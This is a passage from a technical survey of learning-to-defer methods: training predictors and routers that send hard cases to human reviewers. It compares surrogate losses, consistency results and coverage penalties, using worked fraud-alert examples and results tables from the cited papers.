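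The proof assumes that the router stays fixed for a whole round and that the gradients are exact. The published procedure ranks each batch with the latest parameters and estimates the gradient from that batch, so individual steps can raise the loss. The proposition also covers only the ideal router, which knows the expected losses, and not the fitted router the bank would use.

Training can also reduce the loss steadily and still stop at a suboptimal solution. Suppose five alerts have true values of 0, 0, 4, 6 and 10, and analysts can take three of them with a squared error of 1 each. A predictor that gives the same answer for every alert starts at the average, 4. Sending 10 and the two zeros to analysts reduces the loss most, so the predictor keeps 4 and 6 and moves to 5. The same three alerts still go to analysts, and the gradient over the kept alerts is zero, so training stops with a total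 loss of 1 + 1 + 3 = 5. Keeping the two zeros and answering 0 would have given a total loss of 3.

For convex losses, meaning losses shaped like a single bowl, Theorem 7 limits how far the final result can be from the best one. If the predictor fully minimises its loss in each round, the gap in average loss is eventually at most

4H²Λ_max / (Λ_min² (1 − b)²).

Here H is the upper limit on how fast the loss on a case can change as the parameters change, and Λ_min and Λ_max are the smallest and largest curvatures of the loss. The bound loosens as b approaches 1, because fewer cases remain to determine the parameters. The factor 1/(1 − b)² is 1.2 when people can take 10% of the cases, 25 when they can take 80%, and infinite when they can take all of them.

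Even for small b, the theorem guarantees very little. Its proof contains two inequalities that apply to any parameters, trained or not. The gap is at most (Λ_max/2)d², where d is the distance from the best parameters, and d is at most 2H/(Λ_min(1 − b)). Substituting the second into the first gives a bound half as large as the theorem's, so the predictor already satisfied the theorem before training began. In the example with five alerts, if answers must lie between 0 and 10, the theorem's bound on the average gap is 5,000, although no squared error can exceed 100.

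The useful guarantee is therefore the improvement in each round. How good the final predictor and router are is a question for experiments.

### A test on 72 points

Okati and colleagues first tried the procedure on artificial data that a single simple model could not fit everywhere. They drew 72 values of x between −3 and 3. The true answer y followed a gentle S-shaped curve on two stretches of that range and a steep one on the other two. The predictor could use only one S-shaped curve and adjust only its steepness.

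The simulated experts gave the true answer plus random noise. The noise was larger on the gentle stretches (variances of 0.008 and 0.004) than on the steep ones (0.001 and 0.002). The researchers compared four combinations of predictor and router.

| Predictor trained on | Router | Average loss |
|---|---|---|
| All points | None, the predictor decides everything | 0.0053 |
| All points | Best for this predictor | 0.0020 |
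| The points it will keep | Best for the predictor trained on all points | 0.0031 |
| The points it will keep | Best for this predictor | 0.0009 |

The ordinary predictor made moderate errors throughout, since its curve had to pass between the two patterns. The specialised predictor was very accurate on some stretches and very inaccurate on the others, which its router sent to the experts. If a predictor matched the gentle curve exactly and experts took both steep stretches, the expected loss would be (0 + 0.001 + 0 + 0.002)/4 = 0.00075, which is close to the result of 0.0009.

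The third row pairs the specialised predictor with the router designed for the ordinary one. That router gave the specialised predictor some points it was trained to ignore, and sent experts some that the predictor could have handled well. The loss was 0.0031, higher than the 0.0020 that the ordinary predictor achieved with its own best router. So a bank that trains a specialised predictor has to make sure that its router sends experts the cases the predictor was trained to give up.

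Most of the improvement came from routing. Adding a router to the ordinary predictor reduced the loss by 0.0033, and training the predictor for the cases it keeps reduced it by another 0.0011. The researchers trained the specialised predictor with b = 1, so there was no shortage of experts. The example shows that specialisation can help, but not how much it helps when experts can take only a tenth of the cases.

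### Tweets and galaxies

For tests on real data, the researchers needed several human answers for each case, which few public datasets had. They chose Hatespeech and Galaxy Zoo. Hatespeech contains 24,783 tweets with words that often occur in hate speech. Three to five paid crowd workers labelled each tweet as hate speech, offensive or neither. Galaxy Zoo is a citizen-science project, and the researchers used a random sample of 10,000 of its images. At least 30 people had labelled each image as a spiral galaxy or an "early type", which is smoother and rounder.

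The researchers used 60% of each dataset for training, 20% for tuning and 20% for testing. The predictors were neural networks, and each router had the same design as its predictor. The researchers compared people with the model using cross-entropy loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability given to the right label. For people, that probability was the share of annotators who chose the right label. If four out of five chose it, people had the same loss as a model that gave it a probability of 0.8.

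During training, the predictor specialised much as it had on the artificial data. In the early rounds, its losses were similar across the dataset. Later it became more accurate on the cases it kept and much worse on the rest. Training loss was considerably lower when people could take at least 40% of the cases. With less human capacity, the predictor still had to cover most of the dataset, and the loss stayed high.

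They compared their method with four others.

| Method | How it trains the predictor | Which test cases go to people |
|---|---|---|
| Okati and colleagues | On the cases it would keep | Those that the fitted router scores above a cut-off |
| Ordinary predictor with a fitted router | On all cases | Those that a router fitted to this predictor scores above a cut-off |
| Predictor's confidence alone | On all cases | Those the predictor is least sure of |
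| Confidence compared with people's average accuracy | With the division of work in view, assuming people are equally accurate on every case | Those the predictor is least sure of, if its confidence is below people's average accuracy |
| Surrogate loss from Mozannar and Sontag | With "defer" as an extra label | Those on which "defer" most outscores the best answer |

The most informative comparison is between the full method and an ordinary predictor with a fitted router, because the two differ only in how the predictor is trained. The method based on confidence alone is the weaker of Raghu and colleagues' two practical approaches.

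The method of Okati and colleagues had the lowest test error on both datasets, at b = 0.8 for the tweets and b = 0.6 for the galaxies. The paper shows the error rates only as curves. The marked scales run from 10% to 20% for the tweets and from 17% to 23% for the galaxies, so error rates vary by roughly ten and six percentage points across all methods and capacities.

The researchers' claim concerns the lowest point on each curve across all capacities, and those points came when people could take well over half of the cases. It does not establish that their method was ahead at every capacity. For a bank whose analysts can read a tenth of the alerts, only the low-capacity end of each curve matters. Removing a tenth of the training cases usually changes a predictor much less than removing 60% or 80% of them, so these experiments are weak evidence for joint training when reviewers are scarce.

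The lowest error was not at b = 1, which is also odd. A higher limit cannot make the best possible system worse, because the router can leave capacity unused. The extra error at b = 1 must have another cause, such as a predictor with too few cases left to learn from, a router that makes mistakes, or chance variation in the test data. The researchers describe 0.8 and 0.6 as possible optimal levels of automation, but those levels may reflect the training method more than how much work people should do.

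### What the data leave out

In both datasets, the true answer was the label most annotators had chosen. The test drew the human decision from the same set of annotators, so that decision was correct by definition whenever they all agreed.

This favours people over the model. Suppose three annotators answer a yes-or-no question, and each is independently right 80% of the time. Each would disagree with the majority only 16% of the time, and so appear to make fewer errors than the true 20%. A model that was always right would disagree with the majority 10.4% of the time, and those disagreements would count as errors. The bias is smaller for Galaxy Zoo, where more than 30 people labelled each image, though a mistake shared by most of them would still count as correct. All the methods used the same labels, so the bias matters less for comparing them than for deciding how many cases people should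 take.

The training procedure also selects cases using information the router never receives. The theory compares expected losses for cases with the same x, while the procedure compares the losses that actually occurred. Suppose 100 alerts look identical on file, and 30 of them are fraud. The predictor classifies them all as honest. The analysts, who can telephone the customers, identify 27 of the frauds. If the quota is large enough, training sets aside those 27 because the predictor was wrong about them and the analysts were right. Only three of the other 73 alerts are fraud, so the predictor learns to give such alerts a 4% chance of being fraud.

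When the system is in use, the router cannot distinguish the 27 alerts from the others. If it leaves alerts of this kind to the predictor, their fraud rate will be 30%, while the predictor learned a rate of 4%. Averaging the answers of several annotators, as the researchers did, reduces noise in those answers but does not supply information about y that is missing from x.

The tests on tweets and galaxies used fitted routers, so their error rates already include any harm from this mismatch. Okati and colleagues also found that, as intended, the predictor's loss relative to the human loss was higher on test cases the routers sent to people than on those left to the predictor. A bank with less informative files could still see a larger mismatch.

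A fitted router can also exceed the limit on human review. Three of the comparison methods ranked the whole test set first, so they could send people at most a share b of the cases. The routers instead used a cut-off chosen in advance, and the share of new cases above it can vary. On the tweets with b = 0.8, the researchers report that people received "almost" all the cases, but don't give the exact share.

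Finally, all the human answers came from old records. Nobody received cases from the router, so the experiments could not show whether people would work differently on a stream of cases that are hard for the model. Okati and colleagues suggest that future research include trials that change how real work is done, as does Gomez Rodriguez in the lecture. Both also mention an alternative in which people decide every case with advice from the model.

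### Earlier results for simpler models

Before the gradient-based method, members of the same research group studied models simple enough to allow proofs about how cases are divided. For ridge regression, De and colleagues use a greedy algorithm that starts with the predictor deciding every training case and then hands cases to people one at a time. At each step, it refits the predictor without each remaining case in turn and hands over the case whose removal lowers the loss most. The computation grows with the square of the number of training cases, so the algorithm suits small datasets.

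The greedy algorithm always fills its quota of cases for human review. In one experiment on eye images, the researchers made the simulated reviewers accurate on only a fraction of the images. Error fell as the quota grew towards that fraction, then rose as the reviewers received images they judged badly. The gradient-based method avoids this on its training data by never assigning people a case that the predictor handles better.

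De, Okati and colleagues (2020), in *Classification Under Human Assistance*, extended the approach to support vector machines, which separate cases into two classes with a boundary. They proved that this problem is NP-hard too. Their version of the greedy algorithm can leave part of the quota unused, and it did so when they made the simulated experts less accurate.

It also comes with a guarantee. The algorithm's total saving is at least

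(1 − e^(−γ)) × g − c,

where g is the predictor's loss that the best division would remove, c is the human loss that division would add, and γ is a number that depends on the model and the data. For one type of support vector machine, the formula in the paper never proves a γ above 1/8, so the guarantee covers at most about 12% of g. For the more common type, the proven γ also shrinks as the dataset grows. The researchers acknowledge that tighter bounds would better explain how well the algorithm performs in practice.

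They tested the method on three sets of eye images, with 373 to 705 images in each, and never sent more than 20% of the images to people. That limit is much closer to the situation of a bank with few analysts than the conditions that produced the best results on tweets and galaxies. For most of the capacities they tried, the method made fewer errors than two alternatives that trained the predictor on every image.

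One of those comparisons comes close to isolating the effect of training. In these tests, the router's only input was each image's distance from the predictor's boundary. One of the alternatives also chose images by this distance, sending those nearest the boundary to people, so the two systems differed mainly in how the researchers had trained the predictor.

However, the human answers were simulated. Each image had a score from only one expert, which De and colleagues treated as the truth. They generated other experts' answers by drawing scores at random, with the recorded score the most likely. They also assumed that the human error on every training image was known. The ridge regression study made the same assumption and simulated the human answers on its eye images in the same way. These tests show that a specialised predictor can do better at low capacity, but real doctors may struggle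 with the same images as the predictor, in which case sending them those images would help less.

### When one decision affects the next

All of this work treats cases as separate. In driving, handing control to a person changes where the car will be a second later, and so changes the next decision. The gain from a handover therefore includes its effect on everything that follows.

*Learning to Switch Between Machines and Humans* (2020) addresses part of this problem. Its algorithm learns when to switch between fixed machine and human drivers, while learning how each one behaves and how the driving environment responds. The paper proves that the algorithm's total shortfall against the best way of switching grows more slowly than the number of steps, so the average shortfall per step shrinks towards zero. The researchers tested the algorithm in simulations of a partly self-driving car avoiding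 obstacles.

That approach does not adapt the machine driver to the division of work. *Reinforcement Learning Under Algorithmic Triage* (2021) extends joint training to sequential decisions by training both the machine's behaviour and the rule for switching. It uses a two-stage actor-critic method, in which one part chooses actions and another estimates how good their long-term results will be. The resulting machines complemented human behaviour and did better than several alternatives.

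## Loss functions that train the predictor and the router together

The procedure from Okati and colleagues trains the predictor on the cases it will keep, then fits a router to it. A second approach trains both at once, in one network with one smooth loss. Sending the case to a reviewer is an extra answer the network can give, so it labels a fraud alert "honest", "fraud" or "defer".

### The extra-class loss

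Mozannar and Sontag give the network a score g for each of the K possible answers and one more for deferring. The softmax function turns these scores into shares that add up to one:

q_i = exp(g_i) / [ sum of exp(g_k) over all K + 1 options ].

On a training case with true answer y and recorded reviewer's answer h, the loss is

−log q_y − [h = y] · log q_defer,

where [h = y] is 1 if the reviewer was right and 0 otherwise.

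The first term is the ordinary loss for training a classifier, and it falls as the true answer's share, q_y, rises. The second term falls as the share for deferring rises, but it applies only when the reviewer was right. When the reviewer was wrong, only the first term remains, and raising q_y leaves a smaller share for the other options, including deferral. Once trained, the system defers if the deferral score is at least as high as every answer's score.

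To see why this is the right rule, consider many cases with the same x. Let η_y be the fraction whose true answer is y, and let a be the chance that the reviewer is right. The average loss on these cases is

−[ sum of η_y · log q_y over all answers ] − a · log q_defer.

The weights in this formula add up to 1 + a. If option i has weight w_i, the slope of the loss in its score is (1 + a) · q_i − w_i. The loss is convex in the scores, so it is lowest where every slope is zero:

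q_y = η_y / (1 + a) and q_defer = a / (1 + a).

The shares have the same denominator, so "defer" has the largest share when a is greater than every η_y, meaning the reviewer is more likely to be right than the predictor's best guess. Suppose 70% of alerts of some kind are honest and analysts classify 90% of that kind correctly. The shares are 0.37 for "honest", 0.16 for "fraud" and 0.47 for "defer", so the system sends such an alert to an analyst. If analysts were right only 60% of the time, the shares would be 0.44, 0.19 and 0.38, and the predictor would classify the alert.

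Mozannar and Sontag also give a version of their loss for unequal costs, which weights each option by how far its cost is below that of the worst option. With the costs that Alves and colleagues used, an honest application would have 0.057 times the weight of a fraudulent one.

Another variant multiplies the first term by a number α whenever the reviewer was right. Setting α below 1 focuses training on cases that reviewers get wrong, but it can also produce the wrong deferral rule. Suppose the predictor's best guess, "fraud", is right 90% of the time, and reviewers are right 60% of the time whatever the true answer. With α = 0, "fraud" has a weight of 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.36 and deferring has a weight of 0.6, so the system defers to the less accurate reviewer.

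### What consistency guarantees

A surrogate loss is consistent if minimising its expected value, over all possible scoring functions, also minimises the system's expected error. The argument above is a sketch of Mozannar and Sontag's proof that their loss is consistent when α = 1.

Some plausible losses fail this test. *Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice* (Montreuil, Montreuil and colleagues, 2026) studies systems that choose both an expert and what extra information to buy for that expert. Suppose the first expert has a cost of 0.10 without the information and 0.90 with it, while the second has a cost of 0.20 either way. The first expert without the information is the lowest-cost choice. But if the loss multiplies an exponential term for each decision, the router compares 2√(0.10 × 0.90) = 0.60 with 2√(0.20 × 0.20) = 0.40 and picks the second expert, because the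 first expert's score includes the 0.90 cost of an option that nobody would use.

Consistency is a limited guarantee because it assumes unlimited data and a network that can represent any function, and under those conditions specialisation has no benefit. It is also no reason to prefer joint training, since Mozannar and Sontag point out that training separately and then comparing the predictor's confidence with the reviewer's is consistent too.

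### Ranking cases when slots are scarce

The extra-class loss does not include b, so on a day when deferring gets the highest score on more than 200 alerts, the bank still has to choose which 200 to send to the experts.

One option is to rank alerts by how far the deferral score exceeds the best answer's score, as Okati and colleagues did when they tested this loss. With perfect training, this gap is the logarithm of a/η_max, where η_max is the chance that the predictor's best guess is right. The ranking therefore depends on a ratio, but the gain from review is the difference a − η_max. Suppose the analyst's and predictor's chances of being right are 100% and 70% on alert 1, and 75% and 50% on alert 2. The ratios are 1.43 and 1.50, so alert 2 ranks higher, although review would remove 0.30 expected errors on alert 1 and only 0.25 on alert 2.

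To rank by gain, the bank has to work out a, the reviewer's chance of being right, from the network's output. The deferral share is p = a/(1 + a), so a = p/(1 − p). Verma and Nalisnick (2022), in *Calibrated Learning to Defer with One-vs-All Classifiers*, showed that this formula can give probabilities above 1. A share of 0.45 gives the reviewer an 82% chance of being right, but a share of 0.55 gives 122%. With perfect training, p would never exceed one half, because a cannot exceed 1, but softmax allows any share up to 1.

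The researchers tested the loss on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes. The simulated expert was right 75% of the time on five classes and 20% of the time on the other five. The implied chance was above 1 on 39.4% of the 10,000 test images. After they capped those values at 1, the expected calibration error, which is the average gap between the stated chance of being right and the observed frequency, was 7.58 percentage points.

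The fault does not harm a yes-or-no decision with unlimited reviewers, because that decision depends only on which score is highest. It can seriously distort a ranking, however, because near p = 0.5 an error of 0.05 in p changes the implied accuracy by about 0.2, enough to reverse the order of many alerts.

Rounding down to 1 creates a different problem, because the router then ranks the rounded alerts by the predictor's uncertainty alone. The estimated gain on each one is 1 minus the predictor's confidence. The same shortcut sent alert C to a reviewer who could do little with it. If 39% of cases are rounded and reviewers can take 10% of all cases, rounded cases could fill every slot.

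### Two repairs

Verma and Nalisnick replaced softmax with K + 1 separate yes-or-no classifiers, an approach known as one-versus-all. With φ(z) = log(1 + exp(−z)), which is small when z is large, their loss is

φ(g_y) + [ sum of φ(−g_k) over the wrong answers ] + φ(g_defer) if the reviewer was right, or φ(−g_defer) if the reviewer was wrong.

With this loss, the estimated chance that the reviewer is right is 1/(1 + exp(−g_defer)), which always lies between 0 and 1. The loss is consistent and reduced the calibration error on CIFAR-10 from 7.58 to 3.01 points. For each case, the bank can subtract the predictor's estimated chance of being right from the reviewer's, then rank the cases by the difference.

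The drawback is that the classifiers are separate, so the probabilities of "honest" and "fraud" need not add up to one. Verma and Nalisnick also warn that one-versus-all methods may do badly when data are scarce or one class is much rarer than the others, as fraud usually is.

In *In Defense of Softmax Parametrization for Calibrated and Consistent Learning to Defer*, Cao, Mozannar and colleagues (2023) proved that the fault affects any loss of this kind that treats the deferral score and the answer scores interchangeably. They argued that softmax does not cause it. The answers' probabilities must add up to one, but the reviewer's accuracy is a separate quantity, so it should not be included in that total.

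Their repair applies softmax to the K answers alone and estimates the reviewer's accuracy as

exp(g_defer) / [ exp(g_defer) + sum of exp(g_k) over all answers except the highest-scoring one ].

This is never above 1, and it exceeds the best answer's probability exactly when the deferral score is highest, so the decision rule stays the same. The new loss is also consistent.

Cao and colleagues also tested the system when it could defer only 10% of cases. The table gives results for CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes of photographs, and for tweets from the Hatespeech dataset. The simulated expert for the photographs was right 94% of the time on 60 of the classes and guessed on the rest.

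| Data and loss | Share deferred with no limit | Error with no limit | Error with a 10% limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs, extra-class | 59.7% | 18.7% | 59.4% |
| Photographs, one-versus-all | 29.6% | 19.6% | 31.9% |
| Photographs, repaired softmax | 15.3% | 19.3% | 22.9% |
| Tweets, extra-class | 29.8% | 8.7% | 25.5% |
| Tweets, one-versus-all | 22.8% | 9.6% | 16.5% |
| Tweets, repaired softmax | 18.0% | 8.1% | 15.1% |

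On the photographs, systems trained with the three losses perform within a percentage point of each other when the expert has unlimited time. When the expert can review only 10% of the images, the extra-class system makes more than twice as many errors as the repaired softmax. Without a limit, it sent 60% of the images to the expert, and its predictor did poorly when it had to classify most of those images itself. A bank that compares systems without a limit on review could therefore choose the one that will do worst under its real limit.

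### Linear rules and an exact solution

Consistency guarantees don't cover models that are too simple to represent the best rule. Mozannar, Lang and colleagues studied this problem in *Who Should Predict?* (2023) for linear rules, which add up weighted features of a case and decide by whether the total is above zero. Linear rules are common when data are scarce, and data can be scarce here because each training case needs both a true answer and a reviewer's decision.

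Finding a good linear predictor and linear router together is provably hard, even when some pair makes no errors. Unless NP = RP, which most computer scientists doubt, no algorithm can always find, in a reasonable time, a pair that does even slightly better than tossing a coin. Without deferral, finding a linear rule that makes no errors is easy if one exists.

The proof uses a reviewer who always answers "honest". The system then labels an alert "fraud" only if the router sends it to the predictor and the predictor labels it "fraud", so two linear rules have to agree. Finding two such rules from examples is already known to be hard.

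For smaller problems, the researchers found the best pair exactly with a mixed-integer linear program, which minimises a linear formula in which some variables must be whole numbers. For each training case i, r_i is 1 if the case goes to a reviewer and t_i is 1 if the predictor would get it wrong. The program minimises the sum over cases of

max(0, t_i − r_i) + r_i · [h_i ≠ y_i],

with further constraints that tie r_i and t_i to the two linear rules. The first part counts the predictor's errors on cases it keeps, and the second counts the reviewers' errors.

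The limit on review is easy to add as the constraint that the r_i sum to at most b times the number of cases. The program therefore finds the best linear predictor and router for a given capacity, although the limit is guaranteed to hold only on the training cases. The program can also require equal error rates across groups of people.

The program has two yes-or-no variables and four constraints per training case, so a single day's 2,000 alerts need 4,000 variables and 8,000 constraints. Its running time grew with the number of training cases. The researchers call this the biggest bottleneck and recommend the program only for limited data. The program can also overfit the training cases, so it may need a penalty on large weights.

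### RealizableSurrogate

For larger datasets and neural networks, Mozannar and colleagues proposed a different smooth loss, called RealizableSurrogate:

−2 · log( q_y + [h = y] · q_defer ).

When the reviewer was wrong, this loss is twice the ordinary classifier's loss. When the reviewer was right, it depends only on the combined share that the network gives to the true answer and to deferring, so the network can choose either one without a penalty.

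The extra-class loss and RealizableSurrogate differ on cases the reviewer gets right. Suppose the network gives deferring a share of 0.98 and the true answer 0.01. The extra-class loss is then 4.63, because it penalises the low share on the true answer even though the case goes to the reviewer. It would be lowest if deferring and the true answer each had a share of one half. RealizableSurrogate is only 0.02 in the same example, so the predictor can leave such cases to the reviewer and specialise on others.

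The researchers proved that their loss is realizable-consistent, meaning that if some predictor and router of the chosen type make no errors, minimising the loss over models of that type will find such a pair. The result covers linear rules and many neural networks. But the loss is not convex, so gradient descent may stop before reaching the minimum. In their tests with linear rules where a perfect pair existed, gradient descent did find a pair that made no errors on the training data.

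In a harder simulation with 1,000 training cases, the best possible pair of predictor and router had an error of 7.5%. The integer program reached 11.2%, RealizableSurrogate 17.8%, and the extra-class loss, the best of the older methods, 21.4%.

The next table compares the methods' accuracy on simulated data and on recorded human decisions. Each method chose how many cases to defer. The researchers mixed an ordinary classifier's loss into RealizableSurrogate so that the predictor could also learn from deferred cases, and they tuned the proportions.

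| Data | Realizable-Surrogate | Extra-class | One-versus-all | Separate training, comparing confidence with the reviewer's | Separate training, predictor's confidence only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated, perfect linear pair exists | 97.9% | 89.1% | 91.8% | 91.8% | 88.2% |
| CIFAR-10H photographs | 96.9% | 96.0% | 96.3% | 96.8% | 96.6% |
| Hatespeech tweets | 92.4% | 91.3% | 91.9% | 92.1% | 92.6% |
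| ImageNet-16H photographs, most noise | 75.5% | 70.7% | 73.2% | 74.3% | 75.6% |
| Chest X-rays, airspace opacity | 91.3% | 90.8% | 90.6% | 90.5% | 89.9% |

RealizableSurrogate's large lead on the simulated data nearly disappears with real human decisions. On the last four rows, it leads the better of the two separate methods by at most 0.8 points, and on two of them it is slightly behind. Mozannar and colleagues recommend first trying separate training with a comparison of confidence.

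Okati and colleagues' method would be last in every row. The test was not quite fair, because the method was designed to use probabilities estimated from several human decisions per case, and the researchers gave it only one. Madras and colleagues' older loss, which is also realizable-consistent, did better than RealizableSurrogate on the simulated data (99.2%) but worse on the other four.

Mozannar and colleagues left open whether a loss could be both consistent and realizable-consistent. In *Realizable H-Consistent and Bayes-Consistent Loss Functions for Learning to Defer* (2024), Mao, Mohri and Zhong proved that one can, and described a broad family of such losses. They extended this work to several experts in *Mastering Multiple-Expert Routing* (2025).

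### Why more reviewers can make the system worse

With several reviewers, the extra-class loss has one deferral option for each, and it adds a term for every reviewer who was right. If reviewer j is right with probability a_j, the best share for answer y becomes

η_y / (1 + a_1 + a_2 + … + a_J).

Suppose ten analysts are each right 90% of the time, and 70% of alerts of a given type are honest. The shares for "honest" and "fraud" are then 0.07 and 0.03. Their order is still correct, but the gap between them has fallen from 0.40 to 0.04, so small errors in training can reverse the order.

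Liu, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *When More Experts Hurt*, identified this dilution and showed that it can make the whole system worse. They trained a network on ImageNet, a large set of photographs, with simulated experts who each knew five dog breeds especially well. When the number of experts increased from four to 20, the system's error rose from 42.7% to 48.0% with the extra-class loss and from 45.8% to 66.6% with one-versus-all. The added experts should have helped, since a router can always ignore the extra ones.

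One-versus-all estimates each answer's probability separately, so dilution does not explain the second result. But its loss adds a term for every expert, and 20 such terms may dominate the training of the layers that the expert and answer outputs share.

Their remedy, PiCCE, keeps only one reviewer's term per case, that of the reviewer with the highest current deferral score among those who were right. The denominator is then 1 plus the chance that at least one reviewer is right, so it never exceeds 2. With 20 dog experts, the softmax version of PiCCE had an error of 41.3%. On MiceBone, an image dataset with real annotators, going from two annotators to eight raised the extra-class loss's error from 15.2% to 16.7% but lowered PiCCE's from 15.2% to 13.4%.

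PiCCE's proof of consistency assumes that adding the best reviewer to a group raises the chance that at least one member is right more than adding any other reviewer would. This assumption can fail when a team has two similar generalists and a specialist. If both generalists are right on nearly the same 90% of cases, pairing one of them with the specialist can raise that chance more than pairing the two generalists.

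Montreuil, Carlier and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Augmented-Action Surrogates for Multi-Expert Learning-to-Defer*, found a related fault in how PiCCE trains. When two experts are right, only the one with the higher score gets a term in the loss, and softmax pushes the other's score down as if that expert had been wrong. A small early lead can therefore become permanent. In a simulation with a rare specialist, PiCCE never chose the specialist on cases that other experts also got right, while the researchers' own loss chose the specialist on 99.4% of them.

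That loss separates the two tasks. It uses softmax for the answers and a separate yes-or-no classifier for each reviewer:

−log p_y − (λ/J) × [ sum over reviewers of log u_j if reviewer j was right, or log(1 − u_j) if wrong ].

p_y is the probability given to the true answer, u_j is the estimated chance that reviewer j is right, and λ sets the weight of the reviewers' terms. Dividing by J keeps their total weight the same however many reviewers there are.

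The researchers tested the losses on CIFAR-10 with simulated experts whose skills overlapped, and on CIFAR-10H, which has real people's answers.

| System accuracy | 8 simulated experts | 32 simulated experts | 20 human answers per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separated loss | 91.8% | 91.9% | 96.2% |
| One-versus-all | 90.1% | 88.0% | 96.0% |
| PiCCE | 85.8% | 85.9% | 95.6% |
| Repaired softmax | 86.0% | 78.3% | 95.3% |
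| Extra-class | 81.5% | 71.2% | 95.6% |
| Predictor alone | 91.0% | 90.8% | 88.9% |

The losses differ greatly in performance with the simulated experts, which were designed to expose the fault. With human answers, all five perform within a percentage point of each other.

The separated loss also prevents the kind of joint training that Okati and colleagues proposed. Its first term is the ordinary classifier's loss on every case, whatever the reviewers do, so the predictor never specialises. Both tasks can still benefit from sharing the network's early layers. On Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing photographs, sharing those layers raised accuracy from about 95.5% to 95.9%. With separate networks, training both parts together or one after the other gave mean accuracies within 0.1 points of each other.

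None of these smooth losses limits the number of cases sent for review, although several can include a penalty for each deferral. When Montreuil and colleagues raised the penalties in steps, the predictor's share of cases rose from 77.4% to 93.6%, but they had to train at each step to find the resulting share.

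## Holding the reviewers' share to a target during training

The smooth losses in the previous section don't control how many cases go to reviewers, and the bank needs that share to be a tenth. Okati and colleagues fix the share by sorting each batch, but sorting has no useful gradient, so it can't be used in a loss that trains the router. Researchers have instead penalised each deferral, penalised missing the target, adjusted the probabilities that the router learns to match, or replaced sorting with a smooth version.

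### A charge for each deferral

The simplest approach adds a penalty c to the loss for every case that goes to a reviewer. This lowers every gain from review by c, so for a fixed predictor the best router defers a case when its original gain is above c. If c equals the shadow price, this is the threshold rule, and the routing is the same as under the cap, except for ties. For the six alerts with two slots, the router sends only A and B to reviewers at any penalty from 0.08 to just under 0.25.

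The predictor changes during training, so the charge needed to meet the target changes too. Suppose the predictor starts by guessing and has a 0.50 chance of error on every alert. The gains are then 0.48 for D, 0.47 for F, 0.45 for B, 0.40 for A, 0.35 for E and 0.10 for C. The charge has to be between 0.45 and 0.47 for two alerts to be sent to reviewers; at a charge of 0.15, five would be sent. If the predictor learns only from the cases it keeps, a low charge at this stage leaves it with almost nothing to learn from, and the gains on the alerts sent to reviewers stay large.

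With joint training, there may be no charge that gives the target share. Suppose four alerts put 0, 0, 10 and 10 thousand at risk, the predictor gives the same answer for every alert it keeps, and analysts have a squared error of 1.

| Alerts reviewed | Predictor's best answer for the rest | Total loss | With a charge of 40 | With a charge of 60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
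| One of the 10s | 3.3 | 67.7 | 107.7 | 127.7 |
| Both 10s | 0 | 2 | 82 | 122 |

Two reviews are best when the penalty per review is below 49, and none are best when it is above 49, so no penalty leads to exactly one review. With a fixed predictor, some penalty would lead to exactly one, because each further review removes less loss than the one before. Here the second review removes twice as much loss as the first, because it lets the predictor specialise completely.

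Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, make the same argument about deep learning in general. They prove that in convex problems the right fixed charge is the constraint's multiplier, which for review is the shadow price. They also give a simple non-convex problem in which every fixed charge leads to one extreme or the other. Even when a suitable charge exists, finding it can take several training runs. In one example, a search for the charge that would remove half of a network's parameters took seven.

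Their alternative is to adjust the charge during training. Applied to review, the update is

c ← max(0, c + η · (share deferred − b)),

where η sets the size of the step. If the charge is 0.15, η is 0.5 and the router defers 25% of cases against a cap of 10%, the charge rises to 0.225. Ramirez and colleagues tested this kind of update on a classifier whose average predicted probability for one class had to be at least 70%. None of the fixed charges they tried met the target closely, while the adjustable charge did so for a wide range of step sizes. On their non-convex problem, the adjustable charge found the right solution only when they added enough damping to the updates. Without damping, the charge in the example with four alerts could keep swinging above and below 49.

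*Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* uses two adjustable penalties, one that discourages deferral when reviewers receive too many cases and one that encourages it when they receive too few. To have the predictor keep about 40% of cases, the researchers set a target range of 55% to 65% for the reviewers' share.

### A penalty for missing the target

A coverage penalty adds to the loss only when coverage misses its target. Geifman and El-Yaniv (2019), in *SelectiveNet*, trained networks that could decline to answer, with no reviewer to take the declined cases. Their penalty was

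32 × max(0, target coverage − actual coverage)².

A squared penalty has almost no slope near the target, so the best solution slightly exceeds it. For a fixed predictor, the reviewers' share exceeds the target by the shadow price divided by twice the penalty weight. If the shadow price is about 0.12, a weight of 1 sends reviewers an extra 6% of all cases, and the bank's analysts receive 320 alerts instead of 200. With a weight of 32, they receive about 204.

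On test data, the share kept was further from the target. On CIFAR-10, a network trained to keep 75% of images kept 80.2% of the test images, and one trained to keep 95% kept 91.0%. If reviewers had taken the rest, the second network would have sent them 9% of the images instead of the intended 5%.

Geifman and El-Yaniv corrected this by resetting the cut-off using new cases, whose true answers are not needed. With n such cases, the share is within √(ln(2/δ)/(2n)) of the target with probability at least 1 − δ, if future cases come from the same mix. For 2,000 alerts and 95% confidence, the margin is 3 percentage points, or between 140 and 260 reviews a day. The formula allows for the worst case, so the error would usually be smaller.

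They also found that when a network was trained only on the cases it would keep, it settled on the wrong cases to keep before it had learned useful features. They therefore added an extra output that was trained on every case, and its loss made up half of the total.

A penalty can fail completely to hold the reviewers' share to its target. In *Probabilistic Learning to Defer*, Nguyen, Do and Carneiro (2025) tried a penalty equal to a weight times (the predictor's probability of getting the case − target coverage)². On CIFAR-100, with two simulated experts and a target of 0.2, a weight of 1 sent every case to the experts (zero coverage) and a weight of 50 sent every case to the predictor (full coverage). Repeatedly narrowing the range between the two weights did not produce successful training either.

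The first failure may have occurred because, with a weight of 1, the slope of this penalty is at most 2 × 0.2 = 0.4 when coverage is too low, so any larger advantage from deferring outweighs it. That does not explain the second failure, because the penalty for full coverage is very large at a weight of 50. The researchers report that results were highly sensitive to the chosen coverage but do not identify a cause.

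### Several experts and a rising penalty

In *Coverage-Constrained Human-AI Cooperation with Multiple Experts* (Zhang, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024), the weight on the penalty rises during training. The system, called CL2DC, can let the model decide alone, send the case to one particular expert, or combine the model's answer with one expert's. With ten analysts, the router therefore chooses among 21 options. Its loss is

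(average over cases of each option's probability × its loss) + β × [max(0, ε − average probability of the model alone)]².

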